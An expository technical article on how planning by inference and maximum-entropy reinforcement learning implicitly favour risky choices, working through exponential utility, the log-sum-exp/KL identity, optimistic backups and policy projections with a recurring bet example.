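# Hidden risk-seeking in control as inference and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

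## Expected return, exponential utility and the log-sum-exp

Control as inference treats planning as a probability problem. A program assumes that its plan succeeded and computes which actions probably led to that success, rather than searching directly for the actions that earn the most. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a closely related method, trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward while keeping its choices varied. Both are used in robotics and in models of human behaviour, and the fine-tuning of language models relies on similar mathematics.

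Planning by inference gives sensible plans when every action has a certain outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, assuming success also means assuming the luck that success required. The basic version of the method therefore favours plans with a small chance of a high return, even though the reward includes no preference for risk. It ranks plans as an agent with exponential utility would, a form of risk-seeking that control theorists have studied since the 1970s. Several related methods have similar formulas but avoid this problem. Distinguishing them requires a few definitions and one identity.

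### States, policies and returns

The standard model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process. At each step an agent is in some state s, such as a position on a map, and takes an action a. It collects a reward r(s,a), and the environment moves to a new state s' with probability p(s'|s,a). The agent cannot change these probabilities, which are called the dynamics. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is one complete run of states and actions. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan et al., 2025) uses a version in which the process lasts a fixed number of steps and the return is the plain sum of the rewards along the trajectory.

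Randomness in the return can come from both the policy and the environment. The classical objective averages over both and seeks the policy with the highest expected return. An agent with this objective is risk-neutral, so it values a sure 50 and a one-in-twenty chance of 1,000 equally. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) point out in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* that most people take the sure 50.

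Many current algorithms look for a soft policy, which spreads probability over several actions instead of always taking the best one. The probability of an action is usually proportional to exp(value/α), where a higher temperature α makes the policy more random. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the better one has probability 0.52 at α = 10, 0.73 at α = 1, and more than 0.999 at α = 0.1.

Two quantities measure this spreading. The entropy of a distribution q, H(q) = −Σ q log q, is zero when one option is certain and reaches its maximum, log k, when k options are equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q||p) = Σ q log(q/p), measures how far q departs from a reference distribution p. It is never negative, it is zero only when q equals p, and it is infinite if q gives any probability to an option that has zero probability under p.

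### A bet and its certainty equivalent

The problem appears even in a single choice between a safe action and a gamble. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The gamble gives a reward of 4 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is only 0.4 and a risk-neutral agent chooses the safe action.

An agent with exponential utility judges a random return X by E[exp(X/α)] instead of E[X]. Set α = 1. The safe action scores e, about 2.72. The gamble scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × e⁴, about 6.36, and wins easily. Scores on this scale are hard to interpret, so economists convert them into a certainty equivalent, the sure reward that the agent values as much as the gamble. Solving exp(c/α) = E[exp(X/α)] for c gives

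c = α log E[exp(X/α)].

The gamble's certainty equivalent is log 6.36, or 1.85. An agent with these preferences would give up a sure 1.8 for this gamble, which pays 0.4 on average. When α is positive, the certainty equivalent ranks options exactly as the exponential utility does, because the logarithm is increasing.

Much of the literature calls this quantity, or its negative, the entropic risk measure, but sign conventions for its parameter vary. A positive α is risk-seeking and a negative α is risk-averse. Marthe and colleagues use β = 1/α, which keeps the sign, while Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, use β = −1/α, so their positive values are risk-averse. Under any of these conventions, the certainty equivalent of a sure amount is that amount. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is at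 least its mean if the agent is risk-seeking and at most its mean if the agent is risk-averse.

How far above the mean it lies depends on the temperature. For large α, expand the exponential and take the average:

E[exp(X/α)] = 1 + E[X]/α + E[X²]/(2α²) + …

Then use log(1 + u) = u − u²/2 + … and collect the terms in 1/α². They combine into the variance, and multiplying by α gives

α log E[exp(X/α)] = E[X] + Var[X]/(2α) + …

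To this order, the agent receives a bonus for variance that shrinks as the temperature rises, and in the limit of large α only the mean remains. The formula is exact for a normally distributed return, but the gamble's return is far from normal. Its variance is 1.44, so the formula gives 0.47 at α = 10, where the true value is 0.48, and 1.12 at α = 1, where the true value is 1.85. The difference comes from the higher-order terms, which depend on the gamble's skewed distribution.

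At the other end, as α falls towards 0, the certainty equivalent of the gamble approaches 4, the best possible outcome. Factoring that outcome out of the average gives 4 + α log(0.1 + 0.9 exp(−4/α)), and the second term vanishes with α. The limit does not depend on the probability of the best outcome, provided that it is not zero.

| Temperature α | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Preferred action |
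|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.41 | safe |
| 10 | 0.48 | safe |
| 2 | 0.99 | safe |
| 1 | 1.85 | gamble |
| 0.5 | 2.85 | gamble |
| 0.1 | 3.77 | gamble |

The preference flips just below α = 2. This threshold depends on the size of the payoffs, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on choices as dividing the temperature by ten. A temperature that causes little risk-seeking at one reward scale can therefore produce reckless choices at another.

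With negative α, the exponential magnifies losses instead of wins, and can do so just as strongly. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a risky action earns a reward of 1 per step but has a 1% chance, each time, of leading permanently to a state where the reward is −10 per step. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. The risk-neutral calculation narrowly favours the risky action, 0.917 to 0.826. Under the paper's risk-averse exponential criterion, the safe action is worth 0 and the risky one about −47.6.

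When rare outcomes dominate the certainty equivalent in this way, estimating it from data also takes many samples. In the gamble, the one-in-ten win contributes 5.46 of the total score of 6.36, and an agent whose sample contains no wins would estimate the certainty equivalent as 0. Bahrami and colleagues prove that, for an agent learning from a fixed dataset, the worst-case number of samples needed grows exponentially with the effective length of the task divided by the size of α.

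### Why exponential utility suits step-by-step planning

The use of this criterion in sequential problems goes back to Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), which showed how to maximise the certainty equivalent of the reward from a Markov decision process over a finite or unlimited number of steps. The paper started from the condition that if every prize in a lottery rises by the same amount, the certainty equivalent rises by that amount too. A published summary, *[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024), calls this the "delta property". Only linear and exponential utilities satisfy it.

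The exponential case takes one line to check. A sure amount r comes out of the average as a factor, E[exp((r + X)/α)] = exp(r/α) E[exp(X/α)], and the logarithm turns the factor back into a sum:

α log E[exp((r + X)/α)] = r + α log E[exp(X/α)].

In a sequential problem, r can stand for the total reward the agent has already earned. It adds the same amount to the value of every remaining option, so it cannot change the choice between them.

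With other utilities, past earnings can change the best action. Suppose an agent judges returns by their square. If it has earned nothing so far, it scores the safe action at 1 and the gamble at 0.1 × 16 = 1.6, so it gambles. If it has already earned 1, it scores the safe action at 4 and the gamble at 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.4, so it plays safe. A program planning for this agent has to track past earnings as well as the current state, while for an agent with exponential utility the current state is enough. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) describes the benefit in finance, where a trading desk that uses risk-averse exponential utility can work from its current position and the market alone, because an early loss does not change the trades that follow.

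Planning backwards also requires that uncertainty resolve in stages without changing the answer. Here too the exponential works. Average exp(return/α) over everything that can happen after each next state s', then average over s', and the result is the same as averaging over everything at once. Write V(s) for the best certainty equivalent obtainable from state s. The two properties together give

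V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + α log E[exp(V(s')/α)] },

where the expectation runs over next states under the true dynamics. A program can start at the last step, where nothing remains to be earned, and work back to the first. The ordinary risk-neutral recursion has E[V(s')] in place of the logarithmic term. Plain inference produces that same logarithmic term, in what is known as the optimistic backup.

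In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) study problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. They show that, among criteria that vary continuously with the distribution of the return, this kind of backward recursion can exactly optimise only the mean and the exponential family, up to relabelling of the scale. Keeping track of the whole distribution of returns at each step does not enlarge the set. In *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) show that, of all certainty equivalents built from a utility function, only the log-sum-exp family always rises by exactly the sure amount added to the return. These results make it less surprising that a recursion derived from probability theory carries exponential preferences, since few other attitudes to risk would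 fit a recursion of that form.

Discounting makes the agent less sensitive to risk the further ahead it looks. If each step counts for a fraction δ of the one before, the certainty equivalent of δX at temperature α equals δ times the certainty equivalent of X at temperature α/δ, so the effective temperature rises with every step. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* that the best policy may then depend on the time as well as the state. Bahrami and colleagues avoid this by applying the certainty equivalent afresh at each step with a fixed parameter, but their method does not optimise the exponential utility of the total discounted return. Without discounting, the two formulations coincide.

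### The price of changing the odds

The logarithmic average has a second form, and nearly every result about soft methods and risk follows from it. Let p be a distribution over outcomes and f(x) the value of outcome x. For any positive α,

α log E_p[exp(f/α)] = max over q of { E_q[f] − α KL(q||p) },

and the maximum occurs at q*(x) proportional to p(x) exp(f(x)/α).

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that the proof needs nothing beyond the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Write Z for E_p[exp(f/α)], so that q*(x) = p(x) exp(f(x)/α)/Z and log(q*/p) = f/α − log Z. For any distribution q with finite KL(q||p), the definition of the divergence gives

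KL(q||q*) = KL(q||p) − E_q[f]/α + log Z.

Multiply by α and rearrange:

α log Z = E_q[f] − α KL(q||p) + α KL(q||q*).

The left side does not depend on q. The last term on the right is zero when q = q* and positive otherwise, so the sum of the first two terms equals α log Z at q* and is less than α log Z for any other q.

The right-hand side of the identity allows the true distribution p to be replaced with any distribution q, but subtracts a penalty of α for each unit of KL divergence between them. The certainty equivalent is the highest mean return that any q can achieve after this penalty. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive the same trade-off from axioms about the penalty for changing a probability distribution, with the temperature converting units of information into units of utility.

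For the bet at α = 1, leaving the odds unchanged incurs no KL penalty and gives the true mean, 0.4. Raising the chance of a win from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the mean to 2 but incurs a penalty of 0.51, which leaves 1.49. Making the win certain raises the mean to 4 but incurs a penalty of log 10, or 2.30, which leaves 1.70. The mean minus the penalty is largest when the chance of a win is 0.86, which gives a mean of 3.43 and a penalty of 1.58. This maximum, 1.85, is the certainty equivalent from before.

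When p is uniform over k options, KL(q||p) equals log k − H(q), so a charge for departing from p is the same as a bonus for entropy, apart from a constant. The identity becomes

max over q of { E_q[f] + α H(q) } = α log Σ exp(f/α).

The right-hand side is the log-sum-exp, a smoothed version of the maximum, and the best q is the soft policy described earlier. The objective on the left-hand side is that of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning for a single choice if p is uniform over actions, and that of KL-regularised fine-tuning if p is a pretrained language model.

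For negative α, the same algebra gives a minimum instead of a maximum. In effect, an opponent chooses q to lower the expected return, subject to a penalty for moving q away from the original probabilities. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz connect this form of risk aversion to robust planning, which prepares for errors in the assumed probabilities.

The identity does not specify whether p describes the agent's own choices or events outside its control. Ortega and Braun separate the two cases. Applied to actions, a low positive temperature describes a capable decision-maker who can move a long way from its initial habits towards the best option. Applied to observations, the same formula at the same temperature describes an extreme optimist who expects the best possible outcome. An agent can change the probabilities of its own actions, but not its chance of winning the gamble. If it takes the bet because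 of the 1.85, it still wins only one time in ten, and the average payoff is still 0.4.

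## Why conditioning on success makes a planner optimistic about chance

Plain planning by inference assumes success, then infers both the agent's choices and the outcomes of chance events from that assumption in the same way. A few steps of algebra show that this makes the planner optimistic about chance.

### Success as an observation

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) presents the standard version of the method as a graphical model, a diagram of which random variables depend on which. The model starts with a Markov decision process in which the agent draws each action from a reference policy π₀(a|s), which Levine makes uniform over the actions. The probability of a trajectory τ before accounting for reward, p(τ), is the product of the probabilities of its first state, actions and transitions.

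Reward enters the model through an optimality variable at each step, an invented variable that is either "yes" or "no". The probability of "yes" is proportional to exp(r(s,a)/α), so a higher reward makes "yes" more likely. Levine mostly sets the temperature α to 1. Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) keeps α explicit and describes the exponential form as a modelling assumption, chosen so that the result matches entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. Rewards must be zero or less because a probability cannot exceed 1. Subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward ensures this, and it changes no choice in a task of fixed length.

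The program then conditions on "yes" at every step. The exponentials of the separate rewards multiply into the exponential of their sum, the return R(τ), and Bayes' rule gives the trajectory posterior:

p(τ | success) ∝ p(τ) exp(R(τ)/α).

A trajectory scores well in this formula if it was likely and earned a lot of reward. A factor of 0.1 has the same effect on the score whether it comes from an action that the reference policy rarely takes or from an unlikely chance event, although the agent can control only the action.

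### Working backwards from the last step

Listing every trajectory would take far too long, so the program computes probabilities backwards from the end of the task. Let b(s,a) be the probability of "yes" at the current step and every later one, given that the agent is in state s and takes action a. Let b(s) be the same probability before the agent chooses an action. Levine calls these quantities backward messages.

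At the last step only one reward remains, so b(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)/α). Averaging over the actions of the reference policy gives the message for the state:

b(s) = Σ π₀(a|s) b(s,a), summed over actions.

One step earlier, success requires a "yes" now and a "yes" at every step after that. The two probabilities multiply, and since the next state is still unknown, the program averages over it:

b(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)/α) Σ p(s'|s,a) b(s'), summed over next states.

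The program repeats these two operations backward until it reaches the first step. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior policy, which is the probability of each action in state s given success from that step on: π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) b(s,a)/b(s).

The link to ordinary planning appears on a logarithmic scale. Define Q(s,a) = α log b(s,a) and V(s) = α log b(s). The two recursions become

V(s) = α log Σ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α),

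Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + α log E[exp(V(s')/α)],

and the posterior policy becomes π₀(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α). The equation for Q is the optimistic backup. It has the same form as the exponential-utility recursion for a fixed number of steps, although no one put a preference for risk into the model.

Both equations take the logarithm of an average of exponentials. The equation for V averages over actions, and a planner should favour the best ones. The equation for Q averages over next states, which the agent does not choose. Levine points out that one very valuable outcome can dominate this backup even when the likely outcomes are extremely bad. The logarithmic average is never below the plain mean, and V(s') already includes the overestimates from all later steps, so they accumulate as the recursion moves back towards the start.

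When the dynamics are deterministic, a single next state s' has probability 1, so the expectation disappears and the backup becomes Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), the same as that of an ordinary soft planner. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, note that the posterior policy is then also the optimal policy for maximum-entropy control. A robot in a maze where every move works as intended can therefore plan by plain inference without a bias towards risk.

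### What the inferred agent believes about chance

Conditioning on success also changes the transition probabilities. Given that the agent is in state s and takes action a, Bayes' rule multiplies the true probability of each next state by the chance of success from there, b(s') = exp(V(s')/α), and rescales the results to add up to 1:

p(s' | s, a, success) = p(s'|s,a) exp(V(s')/α) / E[exp(V(s')/α)].

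These are the posterior dynamics, which favour next states with high values, especially at low temperatures. They are also the distribution q* from the KL identity, with the true dynamics as p and the value of the next state as f. By that identity, the optimistic backup gives the value for an agent that chooses the next-state probabilities itself and incurs a penalty of α per unit of KL divergence from the true ones. Levine likewise observes that plain inference amounts to assuming that the agent controls the dynamics as well as its actions, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. An agent with even a little of this control would use it to remove the unlikely but terrible outcomes of a risky action. Levine warns that policies based on this assumption can lead to disastrously bad outcomes.

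The penalty is often small. Making an event of probability p certain adds a penalty of α log(1/p), which is 2.3α for a one-in-ten event and 13.8α for a one-in-a-million event. When several lucky events must happen in succession, their probabilities multiply but their penalties add. Suppose an action gives a reward of 12 if three independent one-in-ten events all happen, and nothing otherwise. At α = 1, plain inference values the action at 5.1, which is 12 minus three penalties of 2.3, and ranks it above a sure reward of 5, even though its mean reward is 0.012.

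However, impossible events carry an infinite penalty, so the plan cannot rely on them at any temperature. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to explain why deterministic dynamics do not lead to this optimism. Any departure from a transition with probability 1 gives some weight to an impossible one, so the infinite penalty forces the inferred transitions to equal the true ones.

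In some settings, an agent really can choose its next state, subject to a KL penalty. The model in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* starts from environments such as mazes, where each action leads to exactly one next state. Choosing a distribution over next states is then the same as choosing a distribution over actions, and the KL penalty measures how far the agent departs from its default behaviour. The formula is correct there because none of its terms represents chance. When the environment is itself random, an agent generally cannot fully control the transitions, as Ito and Kashima observe of related methods.

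In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) call this fault "optimistic inference" and describe it as a known challenge for planning as inference. Rawat calls it an artifact of exact inference. More computing power does not help, because even an exact posterior overstates the probability of lucky outcomes.

### The bet under plain inference

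In the earlier bet, the safe action leads to a state worth 1, and the gamble leads to a state worth 4 with probability 0.1 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. At α = 1 the messages are the exponential-utility scores from before, 2.72 for the safe action and 6.36 for the gamble. With a uniform reference policy, the posterior probability of gambling is

6.36 / (6.36 + 2.72) = 0.70.

The posterior dynamics put the chance of winning the gamble at 0.1 × e⁴ / 6.36 = 0.86. The true chance is 0.10.

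Counting runs gives the same numbers. If a coin toss picks the action in each of 2,000 runs, about 1,000 runs are safe, 100 are winning gambles and 900 are losing gambles. Subtracting 4 from every payoff makes the exponentials valid probabilities. A win then counts as a success with probability 1, a safe run with probability e⁻³ (0.050), and a loss with probability e⁻⁴ (0.018). The successes are therefore about 100 wins, 50 safe runs and 16 losses. Of these 166 runs, 116 (70%) are gambles, and 100 of those gambles (86%) are wins.

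These figures correctly describe the successful runs, but they are misleading as a plan for the next run, because the agent can gamble as often as those runs did but can't make the gamble win as often. The posterior predicts an average payoff of 2.7. An agent that follows the posterior policy earns 0.70 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.58 on average, which is less than the 0.70 it would earn by choosing between the actions with a coin toss. A soft policy that ranked the actions by their mean payoffs would gamble with probability 0.35.

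The distortion is sometimes smaller. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) analyses a one-step problem with two actions that each pay either 1 or 0, with different chances of paying. Plain inference exponentiates the payoff and then averages, which gives an action with success probability r the weight re + (1 − r). Entropy-regularised choice averages first and gives it the weight exp(r). If one action pays half the time and the other never pays, the first has probability 0.65 under plain inference and 0.62 under entropy-regularised choice. The better action is more probable under both methods because a higher chance of the same prize raises both the mean payoff and the average of the exponentiated payoff. Plain inference can prefer the worse action only if the options differ in the spread of their payoffs, as they do in the bet.

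### Why cooling makes it worse

Under plain inference, lowering the temperature makes the policy more decisive but does not make it approach ordinary optimal control.

Multiplying every reward in the bet by ten while keeping α = 1 has the same effect on choices as lowering α to 0.1 with the original rewards. The safe action is then worth 10. The gamble pays 40 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 4, but plain inference values it at log(0.9 + 0.1 × e⁴⁰), or about 37.7. The posterior policy chooses the safe action about once in a trillion choices, and the posterior dynamics give the win a probability of almost 1.

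| Temperature α (original rewards) | Probability of gambling | Inferred chance of winning | Average payoff earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 3.6 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.997 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.40 |

No temperature gives a good policy for this bet. At high temperatures the inferred odds are close to the true ones, but the agent chooses almost at random. Lowering the temperature makes the policy decisive but the inferred odds badly wrong. The probability of playing safe peaks at only 0.52, near α = 3.6, because the temperature controls both how firmly the agent acts on its values and how far those values depart from the true averages.

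As the temperature falls, the certainty equivalent of any gamble approaches its best possible outcome, as it did for the bet, so the optimistic backup approaches

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + max V(s'), over every next state that is possible.

This is best-case planning, in which the agent picks the action that would be best if chance produced the best outcome. Even if the original bet had only a one-in-a-million chance of winning, plain inference at α = 0.1 would value it at 2.6, so the agent would choose it over the sure 1.

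Levine says that the solution approaches standard optimal control as α goes to 0. This is about the maximum-entropy objective, in which the temperature α multiplies only the policy's entropy and the expected reward keeps its ordinary meaning. The same limit holds for plain inference when the dynamics are deterministic, but not when they are random.

### Why large losses hardly count

Consider next an action that loses an amount L with probability 0.1 and otherwise pays 0. At α = 1 plain inference values it at

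log(0.9 + 0.1 × exp(−L)).

The exponential can shrink toward zero but cannot become negative, so the value never falls below log 0.9, or −0.105. A loss of 5 already brings the value to −0.1046, and increasing the loss to a million lowers it by less than another 0.001. If the same action also paid a sure 0.2, its value under plain inference would be about 0.095 or more for any L, so it would rank above doing nothing.

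The cap is the KL penalty for assuming that the loss won't happen. To set a probability of 0.1 to zero, the inferred agent has to scale the remaining 0.9 up to 1, which gives a divergence of log(1/0.9) = 0.105. However large the loss, it never counts for more than this penalty, because the agent can always assume it won't happen and take the penalty instead. For a loss of probability p, the cap is −α log(1 − p). At α = 1, this is 0.69 for a loss with a 50% chance and 4.6 for one with a 99% chance, and only a certain loss counts in full.

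Lowering the temperature α also lowers the cap. At α = 0.1, a 10% chance of disaster subtracts at most 0.0105 from an action's value, so the agent becomes less cautious as it becomes more decisive. The cap stays small even when the risk is repeated. A plan with a 10% chance of disaster at each of 20 steps has only a 12% chance of avoiding disaster, yet at α = 1 the danger lowers its value by at most 2.1.

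Someone trying to correct such a planner therefore can't treat rewards and penalties as interchangeable. Raising the penalty for a crash has almost no effect once the cap is near, while raising the reward for a lucky escape raises the plan's value almost one for one.

### Planners that sample

Many programs approximate the trajectory posterior by simulation. A common technique is sequential Monte Carlo, which runs a set of simulated trajectories, called particles, in parallel. After each step, the program gives more weight to particles with higher rewards, then copies those with high weights and drops those with low weights. *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control as Sequential Monte Carlo Inference* (2026) describes the technique as a natural fit for planning because trajectories are sequential.

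The copying step favors particles with good outcomes, whether those outcomes came from good choices or luck. If two particles take the same risky action and one escapes harm by chance, the lucky particle survives and its action spreads through the set. *SPO* (2024), which uses sequential Monte Carlo to improve a learned policy, applies the planner only in deterministic settings. It explains that in random settings, the reweighting can select the dynamics that most favor the agent and so encourage risk-seeking.

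Tolpin's experiments include a small example of this, in which the agent stands on a slippery grid directly below a swamp with a penalty of 5. The goal, with a reward of 5, is next to the swamp, and each move goes in the intended direction only half the time. Moving right starts the shortest route to the goal but risks slipping upward into the swamp, while moving down avoids that risk. The learned policy often moved right when each particle drew its own random outcomes. It mostly moved down when all particles shared the same outcomes, so that the same action on the same visit to a state always led to the same place. The comparison isolates the effect of letting each particle draw its own outcomes, though it doesn't test Levine's model, because Tolpin's method infers whole policies rather than trajectories.

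In a larger experiment, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues generated 5,000 small random decision problems with a controlled amount of randomness and compared several kinds of inference on them. Plain inference made good choices when randomness was low, but when it was high, a method built specifically for planning did better than all the alternatives. A taste for risk cannot explain the poor choices, because every problem gave all or none of its reward at the last step, and with only two possible returns the exponential utility ranks policies exactly as the mean does. The poor choices fit another property of the backward messages, which score each action as if the reference policy would choose all the later ones. In a random environment, an action that works well with random follow-up moves may not be the best one for an agent that can react to what happens.

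## The objective that the inferred policy maximises

Planning by inference leads to two policies that are easy to confuse. The success-maximising policy makes success as likely as possible. The posterior policy reproduces the choices found in successful runs of the reference policy. In the bet at α = 1, the success-maximising policy always gambles, while the posterior policy gambles with probability 0.70. Both are optimistic about chance, but they maximise different objectives and respond differently to the temperature.

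### The policy most likely to succeed

Suppose that the program searches over policies for the one with the highest probability of "yes" at every step. For a policy π, that probability is proportional to E_π[exp(R/α)], where R is the return and the environment follows its true dynamics. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by α gives

α log P(success | π) = α log E_π[exp(R/α)] + constant.

Apart from the constant, the right-hand side is the certainty equivalent of the return. The success-maximising policy therefore exactly maximises expected exponential utility, and it is risk-seeking because α is positive. *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control as Rao-Blackwellized Markovian Score Climbing* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2023) restates this result in terms of costs and credits the argument to 2009 work by Marc Toussaint. It stresses that maximising the likelihood of success is not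 equivalent to minimising the expected cost.

The certainty equivalent of a risk-seeking agent is never below the expected return, so this objective is an upper bound on the one that ordinary control maximises. Raising an upper bound need not raise the quantity it bounds. In the bet, switching from deciding by coin toss whether to gamble to always gambling raises the certainty equivalent from 1.51 to 1.85 but lowers the average payoff from 0.70 to 0.40.

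An optimal policy never needs to randomise. If the policy gambles with probability g, its success score is 2.72(1 − g) + 6.36g, a weighted average that is largest when all the weight is on the higher score. The same argument applies in every state of a longer problem, working back from the last step. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) gives a deterministic optimal policy for the single-agent exponential-utility problem. Marthe and colleagues add that one policy can be optimal for every subproblem, which is not true of most other risk measures.

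The temperature only sets the attitude to risk in the success-maximising policy. At α = 10 the gamble's certainty equivalent is 0.48, so this policy always takes the safe option and earns 1. The posterior policy at the same temperature gambles 49% of the time. As α rises further, the success-maximising policy approaches the ordinary risk-neutral optimum, whereas the posterior policy approaches the reference policy. Anyone free to raise the temperature can therefore remove the risk-seeking from the likelihood objective without making the agent's choices random.

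However, the likelihood objective cannot produce caution. With a negative α, the "yes" variable would become more probable as rewards fell, so a cautious agent would have to minimise its probability. In *Advancing Trajectory Optimization with Approximate Inference*, Watson and Peters call risk-seeking an inherent issue for control-as-inference methods, because the probabilistic objective gives little weight to unlikely trajectories. Their formulation reaches risk neutrality only in a limit.

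The recursions behind the two policies also value later choices differently. The recursion for the success-maximising policy sets V(s) to the highest Q(s,a), since that policy will choose the best action later. The posterior recursion averages exponentials of Q(s,a) over the reference policy's actions. Suppose that, in a deterministic problem, action A leads to a reward of 2, while action B leads to a choice among ten further actions, one worth 3 and nine worth 0. The success-maximising policy takes B and then the action worth 3. With a uniform reference policy and α = 1, the posterior recursion values B at log(0.9 + 0.1 × e³) = 1.07, so the posterior policy takes A with probability 0.72. B's value is low because choosing the single good action requires a large departure from the reference policy.

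### One price for actions and another for chance

In a random environment, the posterior policy combines this softness with optimism about chance. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, separate the two with a problem in which the planner chooses both a policy π and an imagined set of transition probabilities q. The planner pays a price for each unit of KL divergence from the reference policy π₀ and another price for each unit of divergence from the true dynamics p. In terms of rewards, the problem is to maximise

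E[R] − α KL(π||π₀) − ω KL(q||p),

with both divergences summed along the trajectory and the averages taken as if the imagined transitions were real. The policy price is the temperature α, and ω is the transition price.

The KL identity solves the problem one step at a time, from the end backwards. For a given state and action, the best imagined transitions yield

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + ω log E[exp(V(s')/ω)],

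where the expectation uses the true dynamics. Applying the identity again to the choice of action gives the same formulas for V(s) and the policy as in plain inference, with temperature α.

If the transition penalty has infinite weight, the imagined transitions stay equal to the true ones, and the equation for Q becomes the fixed-dynamics backup. Setting the weight of the policy penalty to zero lets the agent freely take the best action. Bhole and colleagues obtain the same special cases by fixing the transitions or dropping the policy penalty. These cases give the following results in the bet.

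| Policy price α | Transition price ω | Resulting problem | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | ordinary control | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | risk-seeking control | 1 |
| 1 | infinite | maximum-entropy control | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | plain inference (posterior policy) | 0.70 |
| 1 | −1 | soft risk-averse control | 0.29 |

In the last row, the negative price makes the planner prepare for unfavourable transitions.

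When the two penalties have equal weights (ω = α), the planner's optimal policy is exactly the posterior policy. The penalties then sum to α times the KL divergence between the imagined trajectory distribution and the original one, p(τ). From a fixed starting state, the planner can choose any distribution over trajectories possible under the reference policy and true dynamics. By the KL identity, the best choice is proportional to p(τ) exp(R(τ)/α), which is the trajectory posterior, and its action probabilities are those of the posterior policy.

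Plain inference therefore uses one temperature to control both randomness and optimism, so no setting of it gave a good policy for the bet. The problem is easy with separate weights, α for the policy and ω for the transitions. At α = 0.1 and ω = 10, the gamble is worth 0.48 and the policy chooses it only 0.5% of the time. If the dynamics are deterministic, ω has no effect.

### Two ways to fit a policy to the posterior

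An agent acting in a random environment faces the true dynamics rather than the imagined transitions, so in general no policy can reproduce the trajectory posterior, p*. In the bet at α = 1, p* consists of 60% winning gambles, 30% safe choices and 10% losing gambles, but even a policy that always gambles wins only 10% of the time. A program can at best find the policy whose distribution over trajectories is closest to p*, and which policy that is depends on the direction of the KL divergence.

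The I-projection minimises KL(policy||p*), where "policy" stands for the distribution of trajectories that the policy produces under the true dynamics. Those dynamics appear in both distributions and cancel in their ratio, which leaves

KL(policy||p*) = KL(π||π₀) − E_π[R]/α + constant,

with the first term summed along the trajectory. Minimising this divergence is the same as maximising the expected return minus α times the policy's divergence from the reference. With a uniform reference policy, that is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Levine describes this method as exact inference when the dynamics are deterministic and as variational inference, a search for the closest distribution within a restricted family, when they are random.

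The M-projection minimises KL(p*||policy). The policy affects this divergence only through the average of Σ log π(a|s) over trajectories drawn from p*. That average is largest when the policy matches the action frequencies of p* in each state. The M-projection therefore gives the posterior policy, which in effect imitates successful runs, including those that succeeded by luck.

In the bet, the I-projection gambles with probability 0.35 and the M-projection with probability 0.70. Their minimum divergences are 0.77 and 1.11, so neither fit is close. The I-projection averages over the runs the policy would produce, in which nine gambles out of ten lose, whereas the M-projection averages over runs in p*, in which six out of seven win. Bhole and colleagues credit Gerhard Neumann with first distinguishing the two projections, in 2011, and with observing that they lead to markedly different policies.

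### What happens when the fit is repeated

A program can use the fitted policy as the next reference policy, compute a new trajectory posterior and fit the policy again. For the M-projection, this is the expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard method for maximising a likelihood when some variables are hidden. The expectation step computes the posterior over trajectories given success, and the maximisation step fits the policy to it. Repeating these two steps never lowers the likelihood of success.

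In the bet, each round multiplies the odds of gambling by 6.36/2.72, or 2.34. With α = 1 and even odds at the start, the policy changes as follows.

| Rounds | Probability of gambling | Certainty equivalent | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.51 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.76 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.81 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.986 | 1.84 | 0.41 |
| limit | 1 | 1.85 | 0.40 |

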